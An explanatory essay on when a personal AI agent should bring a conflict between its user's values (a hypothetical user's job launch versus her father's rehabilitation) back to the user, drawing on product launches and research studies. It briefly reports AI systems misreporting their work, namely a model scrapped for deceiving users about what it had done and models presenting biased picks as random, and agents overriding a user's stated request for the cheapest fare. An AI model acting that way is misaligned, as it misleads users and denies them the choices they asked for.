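# When a personal AI agent should bring a conflict between its user's own values back to the user

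## What a personal agent decides for its user

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person over time, with access to things such as that person's calendar, mail, accounts and memory. That person is called the user, or the principal in law and economics. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, a personal agent keeps a job open for days, resumes it when a reply arrives, and takes steps that other people will treat as the user's own, such as accepting or declining an invitation.

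Some of those steps involve a value conflict, a choice in which two things the user cares about favour different options. The agent can settle the conflict by picking an option itself, or surface it by bringing the choice to the user, as a question or as a proposal that waits for an answer. Escalation judgment is the ability to surface the conflicts that belong with the user and settle the rest.

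The problem is older than language models. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, a guide for developers, traces it back to Calendar Apprentice, a 1994 program by Tom Mitchell and colleagues that learned a person's scheduling habits from corrections. When someone cut a proposed 60-minute meeting to 30, the program used the change as a training example. Eric Horvitz's LookOut (1999), which turned emails into calendar entries, already had to choose between helping, asking and holding back. Later agents handle much more than the calendar tasks these programs were built for.

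### Muse, dots and the decisions they hand back

Meta released its agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that people message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it sends email, books travel, fills out forms and negotiates for its user. It also takes on long projects, such as a yearlong exercise plan. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, it learns from conversations. A month before the release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised everyone an agent that would work around the clock to improve their "relationships, health, career, finances" and more. An agent could plausibly help with each of these separately, but it is less clear what it should do when its user needs the same afternoon for both work and a relationship.

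OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Since late October, some users' dots have also sent them unprompted text messages. Dots began on the expensive plans and reached the Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot noticing a jump in the internet bill, or spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping rearrange the shifts. When the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot around the launch, it turned down a radio show's request because of a clash with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of his test.

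Meta and OpenAI both promise to hand some decisions back to the user. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that shoppers must approve each Muse purchase separately, even if they have connected the store and saved a card. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) describes Wallet, a ChatGPT feature that also completes purchases only with the user's approval. According to Fried's *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026), a dot is supposed to reach out when it needs attention or more detail. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI promises to "keep important decisions in your hands", with Custom Rules for the user's preferences and a separate check before a dot acts.

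The concrete triggers for asking a user's approval mostly depend on the kind of action, such as moving money out of an account. Sending a message is also a trigger, at least for Muse, according to *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on personal agents from three universities in Shanghai and Singapore. Even when a trigger applies, the user can approve the action without considering the value conflict behind it. If an agent drafts a courteous refusal of a job offer and the user taps "approve", the user has checked the email but may not have weighed the job. These triggers can also miss a conflict entirely, since moving a family call costs no money and may not need approval. The phrase "important decisions" comes closer to what is needed, but it doesn't specify which decisions are important to a particular user.

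### Maya's two conflicts

Maya, a hypothetical user, has an agent that manages her calendar, mail and travel. Her manager writes to offer her the lead on a six-week client launch in another city. She wants the work, but she has promised to take her father to stroke rehabilitation during those same weeks. The agent can see both the offer and the promise, and could answer the manager within seconds.

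A smaller conflict comes up every week, when somebody schedules a half-hour meeting over her regular call with her father. It involves the same two values, her work and her father, but far less is at stake each time. The difference between these two cases shows most of what makes it hard for an agent to judge when to bring a conflict back to its user.

Maya's agent also has to stop for reasons unrelated to her values, and it needs to tell these reasons apart because each has a different remedy.

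Sometimes the agent lacks a fact. Suppose Maya has asked for a hotel "near the client", but the client has two offices in the city. The answer exists somewhere, perhaps in an old email, and if the agent can't find it, a one-line question to Maya is enough.

Sometimes the agent lacks permission to act. For example, it has found the right train for a client visit next week, and Maya would clearly want it, but she has never allowed the agent to spend money. According to AI Engineer's guide, an agent must keep what it knows about a person separate from what it may do for them. Remembering that someone prefers afternoon meetings doesn't give it permission to send an invitation. Here the agent needs only Maya's approval to buy the ticket.

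Sometimes other people's rights or rules limit what the agent can decide. The clinic has an evening slot that would free Maya's afternoon, but the appointment is her father's and the clinic accepts changes only from the patient, so Maya's approval would not be enough. Wu and colleagues give a workplace example in which an agent acting for a project manager may postpone an internal launch after engineers find a serious defect, but cannot waive the engineers' objection or rewrite what the sales team promised a customer. The agent takes those decisions to whoever has the authority to make them, who may not be the user.

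A rough test for a value conflict is whether the difficulty remains once the agent has everything else it needs. Even if the agent had the exact dates of the launch and permission to reply to the manager, and the manager and the father would both accept either answer, the user would still have to choose between the launch and the rehabilitation.

Real cases, including the launch, mix the four. Whether the lead could fly home on rehabilitation days is a missing fact, and worth finding out first. The risk is that the agent treats the easiest part of the case as the whole. If it sees only a missing fact, it will ask Maya which days her father goes to the clinic, and then decide for her. If it sees only a missing permission, it will show her a finished reply and ask whether to send it. In both cases, it fails to ask her about the conflict between her values.

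### From settling silently to asking for a rule

An agent has other options between asking the user and not asking. The table lists the possible responses from least to most intrusive, using the example of the meeting scheduled during Maya's weekly call.

| Response | What the agent does | What happens if Maya never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Settle silently | Declines the meeting and does not tell her | The choice stands, and she may never learn of it |
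| Settle and report | Declines the meeting and lists it in an evening summary | The choice stands |
| Take a holding action | Marks the meeting as tentative and leaves the call in place | Both stay possible until the organiser needs an answer |
| Propose and wait | Drafts a request for a later slot and sends it only on her yes | Nothing goes out |
| Ask | Asks which of the two she wants to keep this week | The clash stays open |
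| Ask for a standing rule | Asks how to treat every meeting that lands on the call | The agent goes on handling each clash singly |

The last column separates responses that can look alike on a phone screen. If Maya doesn't reply to "I've declined the 5 o'clock", the decision stands, but the agent must not treat her silence after "Shall I decline the 5 o'clock?" as a yes. According to AI Engineer's guide, denial, expiry and silence do not count as approval.

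Having the agent settle a conflict itself and report the decision afterward works well for choices that Maya can easily undo, provided that the report is true. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A user whose evening summary is unreliable is, in practice, in the same position as one whose agent settles conflicts without telling them.

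A holding action is a reversible step that keeps the options open until the user answers. In an invented example from AI Engineer, the hold on a meeting room runs out in 15 minutes, and the user's next scheduled review is in 75 minutes. One free 120-minute extension would move the expiry to 135 minutes from now, after the review. So the agent extends the hold once and sends no invitation while it waits. It may do this only because the user's existing instructions permit the extension; needing more time would not be enough. For the launch, the equivalent might be a short note to the manager thanking him and asking when he needs an answer. Even that is not quite neutral, since he would learn from it that Maya did not say yes at once.

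A standing rule is an instruction given once that settles a class of later conflicts. It saves questions later, but it belongs at the intrusive end because Maya has to think more when the agent asks for one. She has to consider meetings that nobody has scheduled yet, including the one her manager will call in an emergency. People also forget rules that are still in force. AI Engineer cites a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman in which 23 pairs of people used a simulated voice assistant. Some participants assumed that continuing rules would expire, and only a minority used the feature for reviewing them.

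The agent can combine these responses. For the launch, it should probably send the manager a holding note, check flights and clinic days, and then ask the user.

### Over-asking and under-asking

An agent can fail in two directions. Over-asking means surfacing what it should have settled, and under-asking means settling what it should have surfaced.

Asking the user about every conflict is impractical because nearly every errand involves a small tradeoff. The cheaper flight may leave at an inconvenient hour, and the quieter hotel may be farther from the client. If Maya has to settle each of these, she is back to doing the work she delegated and must also answer the agent's questions. Repeated prompts also encourage people to approve without thinking. Even under this policy, the agent would still have to judge which of the day's many small choices count as conflicts.

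A rule of never asking the user would fail for the launch. Even if the agent guessed correctly that Maya would stay with her father, she would find out afterwards that it had sent a decision about her career and her family under her name while she was in a meeting. If it guessed wrong, her manager may have given the job to somebody else by then.

Users notice more readily when an agent asks too often than when it asks too rarely. Too many questions annoy them immediately, and they complain or switch the agent off. They cannot easily complain about a question they never received, so a maker who tunes an agent by complaints would tend to make it ask less.

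Wu and colleagues propose a score that puts a price on the first failure. Their Agentic Oversight Index is

AOI = U − λP

where U is the value that the agent delivers minus its running costs, squeezed into the range between −1 and 1 by the function tanh. P is the oversight burden on the user, and λ, a positive number, sets how heavily that burden counts. In the version they spell out, the burden is a weighted sum of how often the user must step in, how long supervision takes, how complex the decisions are and how much checking the user has to answer for. They divide this sum by the effort of doing the task with no agent at all. P = 0 means no oversight, and P above 1 means that the agent makes more work than it saves. The score has no floor, so an agent that buries its user in questions can sink as far as it likes.

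By this measure, a question is worth asking when it raises U by more than λ times what it adds to P. In an invented example with λ at 0.5, a question about the launch raises U from 0.2 to 0.7 and P from 0.1 to 0.3, so the score rises from 0.15 to 0.55. A question about the weekly meeting raises U only from 0.60 to 0.62 but P from 0.05 to 0.25, so the score falls from about 0.58 to about 0.50. The agent should therefore ask about the launch and settle the meeting itself, which seems right.

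However, the index undervalues good questions from agents that already do well. Because tanh flattens out, the same small improvement in a result earns about a quarter as much at U = 0.9 as at U = 0.5, while the penalty for asking stays the same. The index also scores an agent across many tasks, so one wrong decision about a launch could barely affect the score if the agent booked several hundred trains well. Wu and colleagues call their formulas illustrative and don't use them to score any product, so the index is best read as a way of stating the tradeoff.

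### A work trip and a parent–teacher meeting

The same paper contains a case very close to Maya's, in which a work trip conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks earlier to attend. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent might first look for a later departure. It should not just delete the meeting, and it should hand the choice to the user only if both commitments turn out to be fixed.

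Looking for a way to keep both commitments is a good default because it asks nothing of the user, and if it succeeds, there is no conflict left to ask about. It also protects the older promise, which an agent could easily overlook if it worked only from the latest request. In Maya's case, the agent would check the clinic's days against the flights before asking her. The agent has to be honest about what counts as keeping both. If she takes a late flight that gets her to the client at two in the morning, she keeps both appointments but loses sleep, and taking her father to only three of his six weeks of rehabilitation is a compromise she has not agreed to.

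The paper also sketches four levels of autonomy, from L0, where the user stays involved in every step, to L3, where the agent runs a whole domain and the user audits it afterwards. One agent can sit at different levels in different domains, and the user can revise goals or take back the delegation at any level. This scheme works well for trains, but the launch is harder to place. It appears as calendar entries, in a domain that Maya may have handed over almost entirely, but it also affects two domains that she has not.

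The bigger gap is that the recipe sends the agent back to the user only when neither obligation can move. In Maya's weekly clash between a meeting and a call with her father, one of them nearly always can. The meeting involves five other people, while her father is at home and will take the call at six, or the next day. An agent that follows the recipe exactly will keep both every week by moving the call. After two months the call no longer has a regular hour, and the recipe has never given the agent a reason to mention the conflict to Maya.

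## Noticing that two of the user's values conflict

An agent has to notice a conflict between its user's values before it can judge whether to raise it with the user, and the message that starts its work may contain no sign of one. The agent that moves Maya's call every week has not disobeyed her, but it has treated each clash as a scheduling problem, which moving the call solves.

### Four steps, run on the launch offer

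An agent can look for value conflicts as follows:

1. List the goals, promises and people that the request touches, including those outside the request.
2. Check each option against every item on the list.
3. If two items favour different options, search for an option that serves both.
4. Flag any conflict that remains.

Maya's manager mentioned a client, a city and six weeks in his email, but not her father, whose illness he may not know about. An agent that reads only that email sees an offer Maya wants and accepts it.

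It is better for the agent to start with what each option would require of Maya. Accepting would take her out of her city for six weeks, so the agent should search her calendar, her messages and its own memory for anything that needs her at home then. It finds her father's clinic appointments, the message in which she promised to take him to them, and a dental check-up.

It can then compare the options, including two that it adds itself while looking for a way to keep both.

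| Option | Her wish to lead the launch | Her promise to her father | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Fulfils it | Breaks it for six weeks | The check-up has to move |
| Decline | Gives it up | Keeps it | Perhaps her next chance to lead |
| Accept and fly home for each session | Fulfils it, if the client tolerates her absences | Keeps it | Her sleep and the travel budget |
| Accept and find her father another driver | Fulfils it | Depends on what she promised | Whoever has to drive |

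Maya can have the check-up a month later and lose nothing, so it isn't part of the conflict. The promise is harder to deal with because her messages may not make clear what she promised. A neighbour with a car can keep the promise for her if it was only that her father would get to the clinic, but not if she promised to be there with him. Unless the flights work out, the agent should flag the conflict and record the two values and the options it has already tried. It may not need to ask Maya, since her values may already settle the choice. The agent can sometimes check this by comparing the options numerically.

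The agent also has to count how often it has moved the weekly call, because no single clash does enough harm to flag.

### Conflicts outside the request

Language models easily find a value conflict when someone has written out both sides. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 everyday dilemmas. GPT-5.5 found a two-sided tension in 195 of them, and Opus 4.8 found one in all 200.

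Models do much worse when the other side of the conflict lies somewhere in thousands of stored facts. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *PACE*, tested this with 3,249 ordinary-looking requests from invented users, each with about 2,000 stored facts, of which about four bear on any one request. In one example, the user asks to register for an exam at 19:00. According to the stored facts, the user's workshop ends at 18:10, the identity documents are at a hotel that the user must reach by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away. To pass, a model had to reach the right verdict for the right reason. These are the pass rates for GPT-5.4-mini:

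| What the model had to read | Requests with a conflict | Requests without one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant facts | 77% | 98% |
| All the facts | 56% | 91% |
| Facts similar in meaning to the request | 34% | 92% |
| Facts from a search for possible conflicts | 59% | 92% |

Finding the facts is only part of the difficulty. The model still failed on almost a quarter of the conflicts when it had only relevant material to read. But searching by similarity to the request clearly works badly, bringing all the relevant facts into the top ten results for only 3% of requests. This is because a relevant fact can look unrelated to the request. For example, an email about a client launch has little in common with a note about a stroke clinic.

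The last row is Kim and colleagues' own method, which resembles the listing step above. A model first lists up to three obstacles that might stand in the way, such as an earlier commitment or a missing resource. The program searches for those as well as for the request, then goes from each fact it finds to related facts. Without the search for obstacles, the pass rate on conflicts fell from 59% to 52%. Even the full method beats reading everything by less than four points.

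A model that notices more conflicts can also raise more false alarms. When given all the facts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 72% of the conflicts but gave the wrong verdict on 18% of the harmless requests, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4-mini. In a personal agent, many of those errors would lead to needless questions for the user.

These are all small, cheap models, and a larger one would probably find more conflicts. But the conflicts in Kim and colleagues' study are mostly about timetables, allergies and closures, which a model can resolve by putting the facts together. A conflict between two values has no factual answer to check against.

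Some agents also fail to look at earlier sessions. According to *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants on long projects, they treat the latest message as a standalone request even when the task depends on those sessions. *Claw-Anything* (2026), another test, includes tasks in which the calendar looks normal and only chats or other unofficial sources reveal the conflict. Maya's promise to her father could easily be in a chat too.

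### Options that seem to serve both values

Searching for an option that serves both values is worthwhile because people often want one. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a "reframed" option that changes the terms of the problem to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. People chose one of the added options in about 60% of the dilemmas.

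An agent may judge a compromise too favorably when it drafted the compromise itself, though. The 15 models in the study chose an added option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. For people, the two rates differed by two percentage points. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Evaluators preferred the models' compromises to the human ones overall. They rated GPT-5's as the best balanced, but less feasible than those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. They only read the compromises, which nobody had to carry out. "Lead the launch remotely on clinic days" sounds balanced, but it fails if the client wants Maya there in person. The agent should therefore find out whether a compromise works before deciding not to raise the conflict with the user.

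### Growth before care

An agent that misses a conflict still acts, and something has to determine which value it favors. For conflicts like Maya's, the most direct evidence comes from *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an existing dataset of real dilemmas posted on Reddit and took the 5,728 from four advice forums: 3,095 from a women's forum, 1,760 about careers, 484 about friendship and 389 from a men's forum. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. The researchers then grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

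GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to pick one option in each dilemma, with no explanation. For any two values i and j, the pairwise winning rate is

R_ij = (times the model picks i over j) / (dilemmas in which i and j compete)

and a value's overall winning rate is the average against its three rivals:

R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3

Suppose a model picks connection over growth in 40 of 100 dilemmas, over achievement in 45 of 100 and over security in 90 of 200. The rates are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.45, and their average, which counts each rival equally, is about 0.43. With this weighting, an average below 0.5 means that the model rejects the value more often than it picks it.

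Benevolence and connection had the lowest rate in all three models (p < 0.001), significantly below exploration and growth in each. Growth also had a higher rate than connection within every forum, although for DeepSeek on the men's forum the gap could have been chance (p = 0.10). Growth and achievement did not differ significantly. An agent with this lean would tend to accept the launch for Maya and move the call.

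Chen and colleagues checked some obvious sources of error. Two of them reviewed 800 of GPT-4o's value labels and accepted 92%, and reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged. The larger problems are in the design. The models had to choose between two options, while a real adviser could have asked a question or suggested a third. Each option was labeled with a single value, although a person may take a promotion partly to support a parent. The researchers also didn't compare the models' choices with what the posters preferred. People often write to a friendship forum because a friendship is going badly, and leaving it may be good advice, so a low score for connection doesn't show that the models chose wrongly for any poster.

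A model can also favour work so consistently that it ignores the stakes. *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song et al., 2025) contains 13,914 stories in which two of a person's roles conflict, and varies how urgent each side is. GPT-4.1's preference for occupational roles was 70 out of 100, compared with 16 for family roles. All ten models did worse than random choice at following urgency. An agent like this could give six weeks of stroke rehabilitation no more weight than one phone call.

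### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the evidence on the newer ones is mixed. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All ten gave benevolence higher priority in concrete conflicts than on a questionnaire. The paper gives full rankings for two of the models. Of ten values, GPT-5.2 ranked benevolence third and Qwen3-Max ranked it second. Both ranked it above achievement and above self-direction, a value close to Chen and colleagues' "growth".

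That looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but when a prompt forbade compromise and demanded an immediate choice, all ten models gave more weight to security and nine gave more to achievement, with no consistent shift in benevolence. An agent that settles a conflict alone while the manager waits for an answer may be closer to this condition than to the calm one.

The software around a model also matters. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) ranks the values that agents act on. Benevolence ranked ninth of ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In Claude Code, adding a prompt raised it to sixth, and adding a skill raised it to fourth.

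The studies suggest that models have leanings, and that these change with the wording, the pressure and the software, so Maya could not work out her agent's leaning from the name of the model. The studies do not establish that today's agents put careers before families.

### Price, popularity and inferred wealth

Similar defaults appear when agents act on websites. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four browser agents, including OpenAI's Operator and one built on Claude Opus 4, on 14 everyday tasks using copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites. They gave the agents a value or preference, such as tradition or cost savings, in some runs but not in others.

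In the 55 usable runs without one, the agents defaulted to discounted or highly rated items. The headphones they bought were on average near the 9th percentile of price, though nobody had told them that the user wanted to save money.

Stating a value helped, but not reliably. One agent that was supposed to respect tradition wrote that it would look for a family-owned or long-established café, but then searched for "coffee shop", filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. The researchers call this a reasoning-action gap. Discount and bestseller badges made matters worse by cutting the search short. With values stated, GPT-4o took 5.9 steps on average without badges and 2.6 with them. Some agents told to be frugal bought headphones with a discount badge even though cheaper ones without a badge were available.

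Each run involved only one value, so the study did not test conflicts directly. It does show that a line such as "Maya values time with her father" in an agent's reasoning is poor evidence that the agent acted on that value. A check for conflicts therefore has to cover the option the agent is about to take.

Agents can also go wrong after reading widely. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to 32 invented users. The request and the 200 options stayed the same, while the users' finances and other circumstances varied. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users in every kind of purchase with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more to wealthier users, and insurance that cost $284 a month more.

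When users state no preference, recommending more expensive flights to wealthier people is hard to call an error, since they may well want a better seat. It is harder to justify when the user asked for the cheapest option. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 was only about $20. The models seldom disclosed that they had weighed price against anything else. An explicit price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

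This complicates the listing step. An agent has to read Maya's mail to find the promise to her father, and the same mail may contain a bank statement. In one of Priyanshu and colleagues' examples, an agent read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat to a user who had asked for the most affordable fare, which was $91. The agent could have used what it found to ask whether comfort mattered on this trip, but it decided for the user.

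### Why the user cannot correct a silent choice

If Maya's agent books a flight for the wrong day, she will notice, because she knows the right day. But suppose it picks a cheap flight that lands at 11 p.m. over a more expensive one that would get her home for dinner with her father. She sees a correct booking at a good price. The ticket doesn't show that there was a choice, so she doesn't know to correct the agent.

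The agent then gets no correction to learn from either, unlike Calendar Apprentice, which could learn from shortened meetings. It may even learn the wrong preferences if its memory treats every booking she accepts as a sign of what she likes.

An agent's own account of the choice may not help her. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had favoured in a separate test, and the models mostly presented their picks as random. The bias persisted even when they had a clock tool they could have used to randomise.

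The other difference is scale. Suppose 100,000 users each face a close choice between work and family, and half of them would choose family. Human assistants with varied leanings would make mistakes in both directions. A single model that picks family 40% of the time would move a net 10,000 choices from family to work. Each user would see only their own decision, which would seem reasonable.

Chen and colleagues call this risk value homogenization, though they did not measure any effect on users. Switching to another company's agent may not avoid it. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Qwen models steered the same invented users in much the same way, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. Earlier, *CCD-Bench* (2025), a test of cultural conflicts, found an "achievement-first" outlook in the advice of widely used models.

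One can reply that any assistant, human or machine, must favour some values over others. An ambitious secretary will move a family call that a sentimental one would keep. Keeping whatever is already in the calendar favours older commitments, and few users would choose to settle the matter by coin toss. If no agent can be neutral, it seems unfair to blame one for favouring some values.

I think the reply is right about neutrality, but it leaves out why a secretary's lean is tolerable. Maya could get to know her secretary's habits and object to them, and her colleagues' secretaries would have different habits. A model's lean may be the same for Maya and all her colleagues, and an update can change it overnight.

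It is more reasonable to ask the agent to favor the values its user would favor where it can, and to tell her where it had to guess. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to put one value above everything else, and both did so for all ten values, which suggests that models can follow a stated value. Real users hold several values at once, and talking with a model may shift them, so matching Maya's priorities is harder than following that instruction. The agent can tell her about a guess in one line of the evening summary, such as "I took the cheaper flight, which gets you home after dinner."

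## Judging whether the user's values already settle the choice

Once Maya's agent has flagged the launch as a conflict between her work and her father, it has to find out whether her values already settle the matter. She may have decided on the day of her father's stroke that no job would take her away during his rehabilitation, but never written it down. She would then already have a preference that the agent doesn't know about.

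Or she may have no preference yet. She has read the email and knows the dates and flights, but she still can't say which option she wants.

These two situations look alike to an agent, which finds evidence for both options in Maya's mail and ends up with a guess close to 50/50. But they need different treatment. If Maya has a preference, more evidence will help, and a good guess can stand in for her answer. If she has none, searching her mail won't reveal one. The agent can learn an existing preference by asking a one-line question, but Maya may need an evening and a talk with her father to make a choice she hasn't made yet.

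### How well relatives predict patients

Medicine has the longest record of people guessing each other's preferences. When a patient can no longer make decisions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by describing an imagined illness to both the patient and the surrogate, asking the patient what care they would want, and asking the surrogate to predict the patient's answer.

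David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler note in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and that discussing treatment beforehand didn't help either. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median accuracy of 71%, but it includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were markedly more accurate. It is therefore unclear how much these discussions help.

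Even these figures may flatter the surrogates, because patients answer some of the questions nearly unanimously. In a stroke study that is also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered a clot-dissolving drug, and the surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

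κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side says yes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For the drug, p_o is 0.96 and p_e is about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18. In another of the study's scenarios it was −0.02.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4% on the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than the rest. In these scenarios, knowing the patient personally gave no measurable advantage over knowing what most Americans want.

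Researchers have since tried to improve on both. For *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' preferences, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reached 70.6% accuracy, making it about as accurate as a relative. Earp and colleagues want to fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing and records but have not yet finished a prototype.

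Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a model has no useful role. If the patient's records contain evidence of what they wanted, people can read it directly, in context. If the records contain none, the model will still produce a plausible answer, which at best reflects what similar people want. The same reasoning applies to personal agents. If Maya once wrote "I'm not leaving Dad alone with this", her agent should find that sentence and rely on it. If the agent instead predicts what someone like Maya would do, its answer is likely to reflect other people's values rather than hers.

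### Language models that stand in for a named person

Tests of language models support the same conclusion. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances and other topics. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who also did.

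| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model was fairly accurate before it had any information about the person, and hundreds of personal answers raised its accuracy by only 0.014. The correlation rose more but stayed low.

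Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain this pattern by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from it

Suppose people rate their willingness to miss a work event for a parent's appointment at 70 out of 100 on average, and Maya rates hers at 90. A program that predicts 70 for everybody will look accurate if most people are close to 70, but it misses how Maya differs from them. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the language model's personal predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

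Random answers and changes of mind explain only part of the deviations. Ahn and colleagues checked this with a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in the deviations was stable, and most of that was specific to particular questions. For example, someone who puts family before appointments may not put family before money. The language model recovered about a tenth of this stable, question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Other models and more detailed descriptions made little difference, and fine-tuning on human answers made this part of the prediction worse.

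An agent should keep a record of what Maya decided the last time a similar conflict came up, since that is much better evidence than a profile of her. This works well for the weekly call, which produces a new case almost every week, but less well for the launch, because she has never had to choose between six weeks away and her father's rehabilitation.

A personal agent can also observe more of its user's life than a questionnaire covers. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models logs of 42 people's daily lives, covering 28 to 44 days each. The models had to predict each person's answers to 100 four-option questions about topics such as food, work and leisure, where guessing would score 25%. They averaged 35% with no information about the person and 47% with the full log, and the best model reached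 55%. When the researchers added a profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 73%.

The logs clearly helped, since four of the models scored 2 to 11 points lower without them. But about half of the events in the logs were synthetic, and a program had written those to contain clues to the person's preferences. Nobody answered the survey twice, so some of the models' errors may be on questions that the person would answer differently a month later. The questions were also about lifestyle, and a choice between two things a person cares about is probably harder to predict.

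Users with unusual priorities may fare worst. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had older models such as GPT-4 fill in a personality questionnaire from people's social media posts. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait, and often gave people at the extremes scores close to the average. If an agent did the same with values, it would fail a user who would give up almost anything for a parent, while still serving users who weigh work and family in the usual way.

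An agent can settle many small conflicts on guesses of this quality, if Maya can see and undo the result. It has to be surer when a wrong guess would do her more harm. "People in her position usually stay" is a weak basis for answering her manager about the launch.

### Which Maya to follow

Suppose the agent finds plenty of evidence about Maya, but it comes from different times. In January she told the agent she wanted to lead a launch this year. In March, after the stroke, she promised to take her father to the clinic. In May she wrote to a friend that she would like to become someone who doesn't always put work first, and the same week she stayed late at the office three times.

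Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the anchoring problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values its user started with, so it may go on advising Maya according to an ambition she has outgrown. One that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever values or aspirations she currently professes, so it may mistake one bad evening for a change in her values. Old records can mislead even about serious matters. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, which draws on an earlier review, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

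Lang proposes that the adviser keep two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to be, and give advice that narrows the gap. The difficulty comes when the user rejects what the models imply. If Maya says "that isn't me", there are three possible explanations:

- The agent has misunderstood her.
- She has changed.
- She still holds the value but is finding it hard to live up to, and would rather disown it.

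Her wording helps a little. "I never wanted that" suggests a misunderstanding, while "I don't want that any more" suggests a change. But someone making excuses could say either, so Lang wants the adviser to ask for reasons, and for more of them when the change is sudden and large, without having the power to veto her decision.

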